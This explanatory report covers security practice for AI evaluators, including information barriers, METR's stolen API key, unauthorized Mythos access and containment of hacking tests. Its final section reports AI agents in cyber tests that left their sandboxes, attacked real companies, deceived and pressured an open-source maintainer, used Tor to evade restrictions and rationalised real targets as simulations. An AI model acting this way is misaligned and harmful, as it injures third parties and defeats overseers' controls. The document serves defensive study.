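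Public bodies have the same problem with freedom-of-information requests. In Britain they normally have to say whether they hold the information, but the law sometimes allows them to "neither confirm nor deny" it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the law, tells public bodies in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information* to handle requests for a given type of information consistently. They may refuse to confirm or deny even if they hold nothing. In one example, the Greater London Authority would not say whether it held information about an official car for the mayor, because either answer could have helped someone who wanted to harm him.

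Under the same guidance, an evaluator can usually answer broad questions. For example, it can say that it tests unreleased models, as METR does, without saying whether it currently has a particular one. Refusing to answer also protects nothing after official confirmation, so if a developer's own safety report names the evaluator, the evaluator may as well confirm its involvement. Refusing is still useful when there is only a rumor, because an official "yes" would tell people more than the rumor did.

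According to the US Office of Government Information Services (OGIS, 2024), an agency that refuses to confirm or deny that records exist ordinarily doesn't search for them first, so its answer can't depend on what a search would find. A small group could get some of this benefit by sending outside questions to a colleague who isn't working on the evaluation and so has no secret to reveal by hesitating.

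METR also limits what its staff say about AI companies. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model stronger than another's on certain tasks, as long as public information supports the remark. Except in official communication, they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a given capability. People know that METR has seen unreleased models, so they may take such a remark as a report on those models.

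An organization can restrict information without lying about it. Conjecture asked employees who faced a direct question to acknowledge that it had a policy of keeping some information secret, and to explain why.

### METR's near miss in May 2026

METR's barriers failed in May 2026, apparently without any loss. Early that month, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The attackers tried to log in with stolen passwords and to obtain access tokens from login services. They also scanned newly launched services for flaws and sent phishing messages to staff. They used AI agents to automate much of the search for weaknesses.

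Around the same time, METR itself accidentally exposed a tool that accepted SQL database queries through the public website where it publishes transcripts. The tool could only read data, and by default it returned only public data, but a bug could have let an outsider reach unpublished results.

The database was meant to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but some data from sensitive models had ended up there by accident. This made the bug more serious than it would otherwise have been.

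The attackers probed the query tool in passing, before METR knew about the campaign. After the tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public-facing services, including the tool. A few days later it put the tool back up, still unaware of the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline again and paid the researcher a bounty.

METR and its security consultants found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read anything non-public, and the attackers did not try the tool again after it came back online. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, work out which transcripts were sensitive and download them without triggering an error message. METR now runs its public services in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in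 a public service can't expose internal data.

The sensitive transcripts were at risk because they were stored outside the information barrier. An information barrier controls who can open a particular database or folder, so it doesn't protect transcripts kept elsewhere.

Separating the public systems makes the next bug of this kind less dangerous, but it doesn't prevent misfiling. Colleagues without authorization could still come across a sensitive transcript in an ordinary internal database. METR's published list of changes includes narrower permissions and more logging of database queries, but no specific check on where transcripts are stored.

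One solution would be for the platform to label transcripts automatically, based on the key used. By METR's definitions, any transcript that comes from an unreleased model's key is sensitive, so the platform could label it from the start. METR could also search its less protected databases for codenames to catch some of the remaining mistakes.

Limiting access worked better in the March theft. The researcher whose app exposed the key had no access to sensitive data or credentials, so the thief couldn't get any there.

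### An embargoed draft and a confidential source

A policy group with no model access can use the same method on a smaller scale. Suppose a six-person group has a draft report that another institute will publish in three weeks. One member also knows the name of an engineer at an AI company who described an incident the company has not made public. The group might adopt these rules.

| | Embargoed draft | Source's name |
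|---|---|---|
| Who may see it | The readers the author agreed to | The person who deals with the source, and one deputy |
| Where they may keep it | One folder that only those readers can open | An encrypted file, away from shared drives, chat and ordinary email |
| How they may discuss it | By a neutral working title, with other readers | By a codename, even with each other |
| When it stops being secret | At publication, except for reviewers' comments and corrected mistakes | Never, unless the source agrees |

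The draft is easier to protect because its secrecy has an end date and its author has set the terms. The main danger is a hasty reader, who might forward the draft to a colleague for a second opinion or paste it into a chatbot, which would send a copy to an AI company that the report may well criticize. METR's warning about calendars applies here too. If a meeting is called "Comments on the institute's export controls report", everyone who can see the calendar learns that the report exists.

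The group has to protect a source's story as well as their name. If 200 employees knew about the incident, repeating the story reveals little about who told it, but if only four knew, the company can question all of them. The group may have to leave out a detail that few people could have known, even if it's the most convincing part of the story.

Ruling people out as the source narrows the list of suspects further. Suppose two of those four employees work in security. If someone from the policy group assures a journalist that the source doesn't work in security, the company has only two suspects left. It is better for the group to answer any question about sources as it would if it had none. The ICO guidance quotes a tribunal that listed protecting sources as one use of refusing to confirm or deny.

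Sensitive information can also be misfiled here. The engineer's first message may have reached an ordinary inbox before anyone realized how sensitive it was. The group then has to find every record of it, including the calendar entry for the first call and any notes in a shared folder, before its rules can protect anyone.

Under Conjecture's policy, each secret project had an access document, which listed everyone who knew about the project and anything they could safely tell others. With a similar document for the source, the policy group would know whom to ask if the source's name got out. Conjecture acknowledged that the list was itself a minor security hazard, but the group can reduce that hazard by using the source's codename in it.

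### What barriers cost

Restricting access to a finding also excludes colleagues who might have spotted a mistake. Suppose, hypothetically, that each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. Three reviewers would all miss it about 51% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 11% of the time. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the extra seven would help less than in this example, but they would still catch some errors that the first three missed.

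Few people can review some of the most important evaluations. Only six METR employees have the access inside Anthropic that EconoTimes described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public-safety and commercial reasons for withholding some safety-related information from the public. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

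METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much outsiders can lose under that arrangement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and such evidence benefits from more reviewers.

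Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators published only an overall judgment, outsiders would struggle to tell a good investigation from a bad one. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, accepts that full transparency isn't possible. The report described METR's methods but did not include its prompts or code. The argument is about publication, but it also applies inside an organization, where a colleague who sees only the team's verdict can't tell whether the team did the work well.

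Barriers also keep people from knowledge they could use. Suppose playful-panda keeps failing a task because of a faulty tool, and another team found the same fault last month while testing a different company's model. If neither team can discuss its work, the team testing playful-panda has to find the fault again. METR's secret copies of its code can cause a similar delay, because a correction in one copy doesn't reach the others until someone transfers it.

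Limited visibility may also delay the discovery of intrusions. The thief who took METR's key in March used it for three weeks. METR attributes this partly to its usage dashboard, which did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests (those a developer turns away because there are too many). METR doesn't say whether it restricted the data for confidentiality.

Conjecture went further than METR's published rules by telling staff to share secret and private information by voice where possible. This reduces the written records that a thief could steal, but also those that a colleague could check six months later. Because the coordinator knew every secret, anyone who got into the coordinator's accounts might have bypassed all the separation between projects.

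How much these limits hinder work depends heavily on what information they cover. METR lets more of its staff see its tasks, methods and infrastructure, so a colleague can find a flaw in a test without seeing an unreleased model's answers. Codenames could allow a little more review. A statistician could check the scores of a model codenamed playful-panda without knowing whose it was, although an unexpectedly high score would itself be sensitive. METR's published rules don't seem to allow this, since they restrict information about a model's capabilities to the researchers directly involved.

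A simpler option is to bring in one reviewer from outside the team before it finishes its analysis. In a team of four, this adds a fifth person who could leak, but it may be the only outside review the work gets, so it seems worthwhile for most evaluations. It is less worthwhile when the sensitive information is the name of a confidential source. A second person may need the name to judge whether the source is credible, but telling a third would add little except another chance of a slip.

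## Protecting the credentials that open AI models

An information barrier can keep most of an evaluator's staff from learning that an unreleased model exists, but it can't stop someone who steals the API key from using the model, because the developer's servers accept any valid key. METR has described how it protects its access to models and, separately, how it lost a key despite its precautions.

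### From a laptop to an unreleased model

Under the controls that METR described in February 2026, a researcher's prompt to the model codenamed playful-panda has to go through a login, a device check, a private network and a proxy.

METR's identity provider, the central service that confirms who someone is before other services let them in, accepts only FIDO2. This is an open standard for logging in with a cryptographic key instead of a password or a typed code. The key is usually stored in a small USB device (a "hardware key") or in a secure chip inside a phone or laptop.

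When the researcher registers a hardware key with a website, the device creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps the private number and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a new random number, the researcher touches the device, and the device signs the random number with its private number. The website checks the signature with the public number. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next login needs a signature on a different random number.

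FIDO2 resists phishing because the browser and the login device check the web address, so a person doesn't have to notice a wrong one. The device has a separate pair of numbers for each website, and the browser identifies the site requesting the login. On a fake page with a slightly different address, the device has no matching pair, so it signs nothing. TA419's fake OneDrive page, which relied on passwords and one-time codes, would have failed against an account that accepted only FIDO2. An attacker can still phish an account that allows a password as a backup.

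FIDO2 protects the login but not the session that follows. After the researcher logs in, the browser holds a session cookie, which malicious software on the laptop could copy. That is one reason to check the device too. Most METR services accept logins only from devices that METR has approved. METR also manages its computers centrally and limits which programs and browser extensions can run on them.

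Next, the researcher must use the same central login to connect to METR's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into its internal systems. The services that pass requests to models have addresses only inside private networks, so nobody can reach them directly from the internet.

The last check happens at a proxy, a program between the staff and the models. It requires a valid token, a string that proves permission, with every request. If METR took the researcher off the playful-panda team at noon, a proxy like this could refuse a prompt at 12:01, even though the researcher was still logged in. A proxy can also store the developer's API key and add it to each request, so the key never reaches anyone's laptop. METR hasn't said whether its proxy does this.

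An attacker who defeats just one of these layers gains fairly little.

| Layer | One way to defeat it | What the attacker gains from that alone |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 login | Steal a researcher's hardware key and its PIN | Entry to services that don't check the device, which are a minority at METR |
| Approved device | Steal a laptop | Any readable files on it, but no way to log in |
| Private network | Break into a server inside it | Internal services to search for flaws, but no token for the proxy |
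| Proxy | Copy a valid token | Nothing from outside, because the proxy is on the private network |

The four layers are less independent than they look in the table. Malicious software on an approved laptop could get past all of them if it ran while the researcher was working, because the researcher would already have logged in, connected and obtained a token. METR makes this harder by limiting programs and extensions. It also collects logs from most of its platforms in one system that searches them for signs of a hijacked account, and it escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours.

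A thief who gets the developer's API key itself may not need to defeat any of the layers. The key works from anywhere, without access to METR's systems, unless the developer accepts it only from the evaluator's network addresses.

Anthropic uses some of the same controls to protect its models' parameters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists ten controls, including hardware keys, device authorization, separated networks and an hourly login for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the parameters, a rule that METR's account doesn't mention. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, so the list is poor evidence of how well the controls work.

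### Limits on the key itself

The owner of an API key needs to limit in advance what a thief could do with it. A key's *scope* is the set of models and actions it allows. Its *lifetime* is how long it works before it expires. *Rotation* means replacing a key with a new one, and *revocation* means canceling a key before it expires. A *spending limit* is the amount above which the provider refuses further requests. A spending alert is weaker because it only sends a message that somebody has to read and act on.

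Rotating a stolen key does not stop the thief if the old key still works. After its break-in, Braintrust therefore urged all its customers to revoke their keys as well as rotate them, although it had confirmed only one affected customer at that point, according to Secure Blink.

An evaluator should also have separate keys for public and sensitive models. Researchers use public models all day in scripts, notebooks and quick experiments, and they leave copies of the key in many of them. If the same key opened an unreleased model, every copy would need the protection that METR gives its more sensitive categories of data. Following those rules would make researchers' work much slower, and some would break them.

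Separate keys also make misuse easier to notice. Only a few people should use playful-panda's key, and only while testing the model, so a burst of requests two weeks after testing ends is clearly suspicious. The same burst on a key that 20 researchers use for everything might be a legitimate experiment.

### How METR lost a key in March 2026

The theft began with a tool that a METR researcher had set up to run AI agents. According to METR, the researcher ran the agents on a personal server that was rented from Amazon's cloud service and held a METR key for public models. The researcher deliberately gave the server a public web address but put a Google login in front of it, which should have kept strangers out.

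METR describes the app as "vibe-coded", which generally means that an AI model wrote the code and the person judged it mainly by whether it seemed to work. The app had a fault that silently switched off the login check. Engineers call this failing open. A login check should instead keep everyone out when it fails. METR hasn't published the faulty code, but typically in this kind of mistake, an app can't find its login settings and lets everyone in. The app would appear to work for the researcher whether or not the login check was on.

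The server was open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the thief found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. Such lists are easy to get because a website needs a certificate before browsers will trust its encrypted connection, and the organizations that issue certificates record them in public logs. Strangers can therefore find a new site within hours, even if its owner has told nobody the address.

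The thief then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent disclosed it. The thief also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a server remotely, which provided a way back in without the faulty login page. Over three weeks, the thief used the stolen API key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. Its staff were used to enormous volumes of requests and to strange rate-limit errors that often meant nothing, because large tests of unreleased models produce both. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the data on rate-limited requests. METR also wasn't paying for the usage, so there was no bill to alarm anyone and no natural limit on the usage. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

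When METR realized that the increase didn't come from any evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's server. It cut off all the researcher's access, shut down the server, and then copied the server's contents for investigation. It also replaced every credential on the server, copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and told the AI company whose credits the thief had used. METR's security consultant, Calif, made its own assessment and confirmed METR's findings. METR found no sign that the thief had taken anything beyond the one key.

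METR then tightened its rules against putting its credentials or data on machines it doesn't control, and began to require a security review before a researcher puts an app on the public internet. It added spending alerts where it could, began monitoring for unusual key use, and made its credentials expire sooner. It also tried to remove uninformative alerts.

### Which controls would have stopped the thief

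The four layers that METR had described a month earlier were almost irrelevant to the theft. The thief didn't log in to METR, use one of its laptops or enter its private network, and the stolen key was for the model provider, so it could be used without going through the proxy. The theft doesn't show that the layers were weak, because the researcher had put a copy of the key somewhere they didn't cover.

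The key's narrow scope did the most to limit the harm, because it gave access only to models that anyone with a credit card could use. Three weeks of unauthorized access to a model with reduced safeguards would have been a much bigger problem for METR than losing $600,000 in credits.

After scope, the loss depended mainly on how long METR took to notice the theft. The $600,000 loss over 21 days averages about $28,600 a day. At that rate, stopping the thief after two days would have limited the loss to about $57,000, and after a week to about $200,000. These are rough figures, because METR hasn't published daily usage, and the thief may have started slowly.

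A small software company in Mexico lost money even faster. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), someone used its stolen key to run up a bill of about $82,000 for Google's Gemini models in roughly two days, when the company normally spent about $180 a month. Google had not reduced the bill when the story appeared. Because the company normally spent so little, even a crude spending alert would have caught the theft in the first hour or so. METR's usage was so large and irregular that a similar alert might have gone off whenever someone started an evaluation.

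A better alarm for an evaluator would compare usage with the evaluator's known work. METR eventually discovered the theft this way, when it realized that no evaluation explained the increase. If each project had its own key and a rough usage estimate, someone could make that comparison in a few minutes every morning and spot usage that belonged to no project, even in a busy week.

A spending limit would have capped the losses even if nobody had noticed the theft. At $2,000 a day, for example, the thief could have taken at most $42,000 in three weeks. But a limit can also stop a legitimate test halfway through, perhaps just before a deadline. An evaluator whose provider doesn't offer limits could send its requests through its own proxy and count them there, but that only works if researchers don't also have the provider's key.

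A key with a one-day lifetime probably wouldn't, by itself, have limited the loss to a single day. The researcher's agents needed a working key, so either the server would have fetched a new one each morning or the researcher would have put one there. The thief could log in to the server and copy each new key. Rotation has the same weakness, so an organization has to lock the intruder out of the machine before it puts a new key there.

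Short key lifetimes help in other situations. If a thief had copied a one-day key and then lost access to the server, the key would have stopped working within a day. A short lifetime would also have helped if the researcher had abandoned the server after a few days and nothing was renewing the key automatically.

The agent's readiness to disclose the key suggests that keys should also be kept where agents can't read them. Anthropic now asks for this when outside testers run hacking evaluations. If the researcher's agents had sent their requests through a proxy that added the key, the thief could still have used the models while controlling the server. But the thief couldn't have taken the key, and shutting down the server would have ended the thief's access.

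### The contractor who could reach Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders got into a much more sensitive model, Claude Mythos Preview, without breaking any login. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and a person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

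One member of the forum had permission to use Anthropic models through work for a contractor that evaluated them. According to the longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed. The source said the group avoided hacking tasks and tried things like building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

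Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what was probably the same case, though the details differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes the report's account. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to ai.rud.is, the flaw was in a data-collection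 platform and the access ran through the vendor's environment.

The month, the model and the access through a vendor match Bloomberg's story. But Bloomberg's source described access that relied on a contractor's existing permission and a good guess, and did not mention a flaw or a newly obtained key. Both accounts may be incomplete, or there may have been two incidents. In both accounts, someone with legitimate access through a vendor went further than the job required.

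Small evaluators should take the case seriously because the contractor's company evaluated AI models. It may be the closest known example of a leak through an evaluator. But Bloomberg didn't name the company, and "evaluating" could mean rating a model's answers for use in training, which is ordinary work for a data-labeling firm and quite different from what METR does.

### Borrowed access compared with a stolen key

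The thief who took METR's key was a stranger who used it heavily. According to Bloomberg, the Mythos group included a person with real permission and tried to look ordinary. Many defenses against strangers don't work in that situation. FIDO2 would still let a contractor with permission log in. A device check doesn't help if the contractor uses an approved laptop while friends suggest prompts. A spending limit won't stop someone who is building a few simple websites.

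Anyone who works out the naming pattern can find a hidden address, so hiding a model's address doesn't control access to it. Limiting the scope of the contractor's account to the models that the job required would also have helped, because the group could then have guessed the right address and still been refused. Anthropic hasn't published how it set the permissions, but the group's success suggests that they were broader than necessary.

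Usage volume eventually exposed METR's thief, but for borrowed access, evaluators need to look for accounts using models their owners aren't assigned to test. They can do this if they log which model each person uses and keep an up-to-date list of who is working on what. METR's evaluation platform already restricts transcripts by person and model, so it should have most of the necessary information.

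Canceling a stolen key locks out the thief, though it disrupts everyone else's work for an afternoon. But if a contractor's account has an excessive permission, canceling that account may leave the same permission on a hundred others. METR periodically reviews its staff's access as a backup to its normal process for adding and removing people. These reviews matter most for contractors, who often finish a project without a departure that would remind someone to close their account.

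*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports his general point. If each person independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting a friend in, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people would do so is about 86%. For a team of six, it is about 0.6%, which is an advantage for small evaluators as long as they keep the team that small. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but nothing in the published accounts supports that.

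Borrowed access is more worrying than the METR theft in one respect, because the Mythos group used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. The METR thief took far more computing time, but only on public models. The evidence that the Mythos group did nothing harmful comes largely from the group's own side.

Developers may catch some misuse that an evaluator misses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some recent attempts to misuse its models involved stolen or misappropriated customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time. An evaluator that asks the developer not to store its prompts, perhaps to keep its test questions secret, gives up some of that protection. For business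 customers, Anthropic proposes storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. If evaluators could get the same arrangement, they would give up less secrecy for a chance of detecting the use of stolen credentials.

### AI-written tools and personal machines

The March theft started when a researcher who wanted a convenient way to run agents had a model write an app, then put it on a server that was easy to set up. Small research groups do this constantly. An AI model can now write such an app in an afternoon. Ten years ago, it might have taken a week to build, which would have given a colleague time to ask where it was going to run.

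AI-written code isn't necessarily worse than what a hurried researcher would write, but the researcher may never read it. Also, a broken login check, unlike a broken chart, can't be seen in normal use. When the check stops working, users still get in, and this looks like a normal login, especially to someone who expects the browser to remember them.

Security failures can go unnoticed at large companies too. The Next Web reports that a setting on Anthropic's human feedback platforms switched off both the biological weapons filters and the logging of flagged conversations, and that nobody noticed for 11 months. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent used by an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company's logging and automated monitoring didn't cover the employee's AI use, so the missing jobs were the first sign of a problem. A small group is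 more exposed mainly because it may have nobody whose job is to look for mistakes like these.

Before sharing a new tool's address, its author can run two tests that take about five minutes. The first is to open the address in a private browser window, without logging in, and see whether the tool lets them through. The second is to remove the login settings and restart the tool. If it still opens, it fails open. Either test might have caught the fault in March, depending on what triggered it.

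Moving the login check out of the app and into a separate service that screens every visitor is safer still, because a bug in the app's code then can't switch off the check. Many internal tools don't need a public address. If the researcher had put the agents' server behind METR's VPN, the thief could not have reached it from the open internet, even with the login check broken.

A personal server creates problems that careful coding can't fix. The organization may not know the server exists, so nobody updates it, collects its logs or shuts it down when the researcher moves to another project. In an emergency, investigators also need its owner's cooperation to examine it. METR's clearer rule against putting its credentials on such machines addresses these problems.

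The rule will be hard to enforce if the approved route is much slower. A week-long review would push some researchers back to their own servers, where mistakes are less visible. It would probably be better to give them a company-controlled server for experiments that already requires a login, and a low-limit key they can use without asking.

METR's single incident can't establish how often AI-written tools leak keys. But METR suspects the thief was searching specifically for sites like this one, which is a bad sign for other groups. The attackers who targeted METR in May also scanned its newly launched services for flaws. Small groups can no longer count on a half-finished tool being too obscure to find.

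## Keeping tests of capable models within bounds

An evaluator that tests hacking ability has to guard against outsiders, like the thief who took METR's key in March, and also stop its own experiments from reaching strangers. In 2026, AI models attacked real people and companies from the test environments of two evaluators, and neither evaluator noticed straight away.

A hacking test usually takes place in a cyber range, a simulated network with invented companies and planted weaknesses. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model tries to break into a machine on that network and retrieve hidden information called the flag. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine its actions. The model can run commands, install tools and continue for hundreds of steps, often with reduced safeguards.

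Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) argues that it is no longer safe to assume a range is harmless just because nothing in it is real, since a capable agent is a threat even where it can't reach any sensitive data. The agent can use the range as a base for attacking someone else. If the environment also contains a working API key or another client's transcripts, the evaluator's own secrets are at risk too.

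### Open by mistake, open on purpose, or broken open

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they took the answers to the test. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* explains that the environment gave the models no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages and moved from there to a machine that was online.

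Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models Irregular tested didn't have to break out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had opened its connection on purpose. A case at the Chinese company Moonshot AI falls between these two, since the article's introduction, as EDRM (2026) republished it, attributes the case to an overly permissive allowlist (the list of outside addresses a test may contact).

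A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) groups several of these cases together as "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access". That description fits OpenAI's case but not Irregular's, and the difference affects what an evaluator should fix.

| What went wrong | Example | Most useful defense |
|---|---|---|
| Testers believed the environment was closed, but it was open | Irregular | Test the connection before every evaluation |
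| Testers opened it and the model misused the access | AISI | Limit which outside systems the model can reach, and watch it live |
| The model broke through a closed barrier | OpenAI | Offer fewer services inside the sandbox, and put a second barrier behind the first |

### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The developers' hacking filters were disabled, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between July 25 and July 28.

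Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts it left behind.

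In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to follow. According to Scientific American, AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without being specifically told to. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

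On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

The response to the alert was fast, but the behavior had begun up to three days earlier, on a Saturday. Detection involved some luck. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project, and might have gone unnoticed for longer on an ordinary connection.

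AISI thinks the task's difficulty contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

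### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organizations in total. All six involved Irregular's test environment, and the earliest dated from April.

The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, so when Claude reached real systems, it assumed they were part of the exercise. In four runs, it attacked a company whose real web domain matched the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

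OpenAI reported that one of its models also attacked a real site that shared the fictional target's name, and used credentials it found to operate the site. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company during testing with Irregular and changed that company's internal systems.

In its August statement, Irregular said that it normally checks invented names against real companies and websites, but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. It had given the models the target's correct address inside the simulation, and nearly all the runs stayed there. Irregular attributed the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three, only one of which involved the matching name. Irregular may have meant the problem its customers shared, but someone who read only its summary would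 underestimate how much went wrong.

The companies mostly call the open connection a "misconfiguration". Anthropic also calls it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which suggests the two had different ideas of what the environment allowed. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and people working at that speed are likely to skip any check that isn't automatic.

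### Scope, network access and credentials

A written scope defines which systems a model may attack, what it may do to them and which networks it may use. The evaluator and the developer need to agree on it, and the prompt and network settings need to match it. At Irregular, the prompt described a closed environment, but the network was open.

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the test's scope in each prompt as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the model discovers a connection, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" gives the model a reason to think the connection must be fake.

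Better prompts won't be enough, since AISI's agents went out of bounds even though their prompt set some limits. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 partly for small and medium organizations, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Anthropic's default for hacking tests is a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. It wants evaluators to verify this before every evaluation. An easy part of that check is trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox and confirming that the attempt fails. Anthropic also wants the model to look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

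Irregular plans to recheck fictional domain names before each run because people register new domains all the time. Evaluators could also use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register names under it. That would prevent clashes with real domains, although the model might recognize from the ending that it is in a test.

Evaluators should also confirm that the model can solve the task by the intended route. Both AISI and Anthropic concluded that agents are more likely to stray out of bounds when a task is impossible or its target is offline. Someone can usually catch either problem by working through the challenge once.

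Credentials planted in a range should be fake, so that they open nothing outside it. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, so a credential that one agent creates can help another go further. If an agent needs a real credential, the Australian guidance recommends a short-lived one.

### Noticing and stopping a stray run

Neither AISI nor Irregular had monitoring that could reliably stop a model as soon as it left the test. Irregular argues that this is hard because ordinary security tools also flag the hacking that the test allows. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

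If one run in 10,000 goes out of bounds, and a monitor catches every such run but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff would have to review about 100 false alarms for each real incident. Reading a sample of transcripts afterward is easier but misses too many incidents. A random 5% sample of Anthropic's runs would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

Tests are much easier to monitor on a closed network. If a test should contact only the model's API, any other outside connection is a reason to stop it, and there is no need to judge whether the model's behavior looks suspicious. In a test with open internet access, a person or a program has to make that judgment for every connection.

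Testers can also watch the model's written reasoning for signs that its target is real. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real and kept going. Mythos 5 recognized early that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor that ended a run whenever the model suspected its target was real would probably have stopped both. It would also end some good runs, because models can suspect that a realistic simulation is real.

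Evaluators need to choose stop conditions before the test and decide who can act on them. Anthropic's monitor blocks a flagged action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. A weekend rehearsal would be sensible for a small group, because the only person who knows how to shut down the machines may be away then.

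An internal Anthropic research model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but by then it had already broken in. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better but cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. On October 23, AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they realize they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how a model would treat a target it believed was real.

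### Whom to tell, and how soon

The owners of systems that a model has entered need to know first, because they may still need to replace stolen passwords or repair altered code. The two organizations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. The developer also needs to know so that it can check its other tests, and so do any other clients that used the same environment.

| | AISI | Irregular |
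|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | July 25 | April |
| Discovery | July 28, by AISI's security monitoring | July 23–24, by Anthropic's review |
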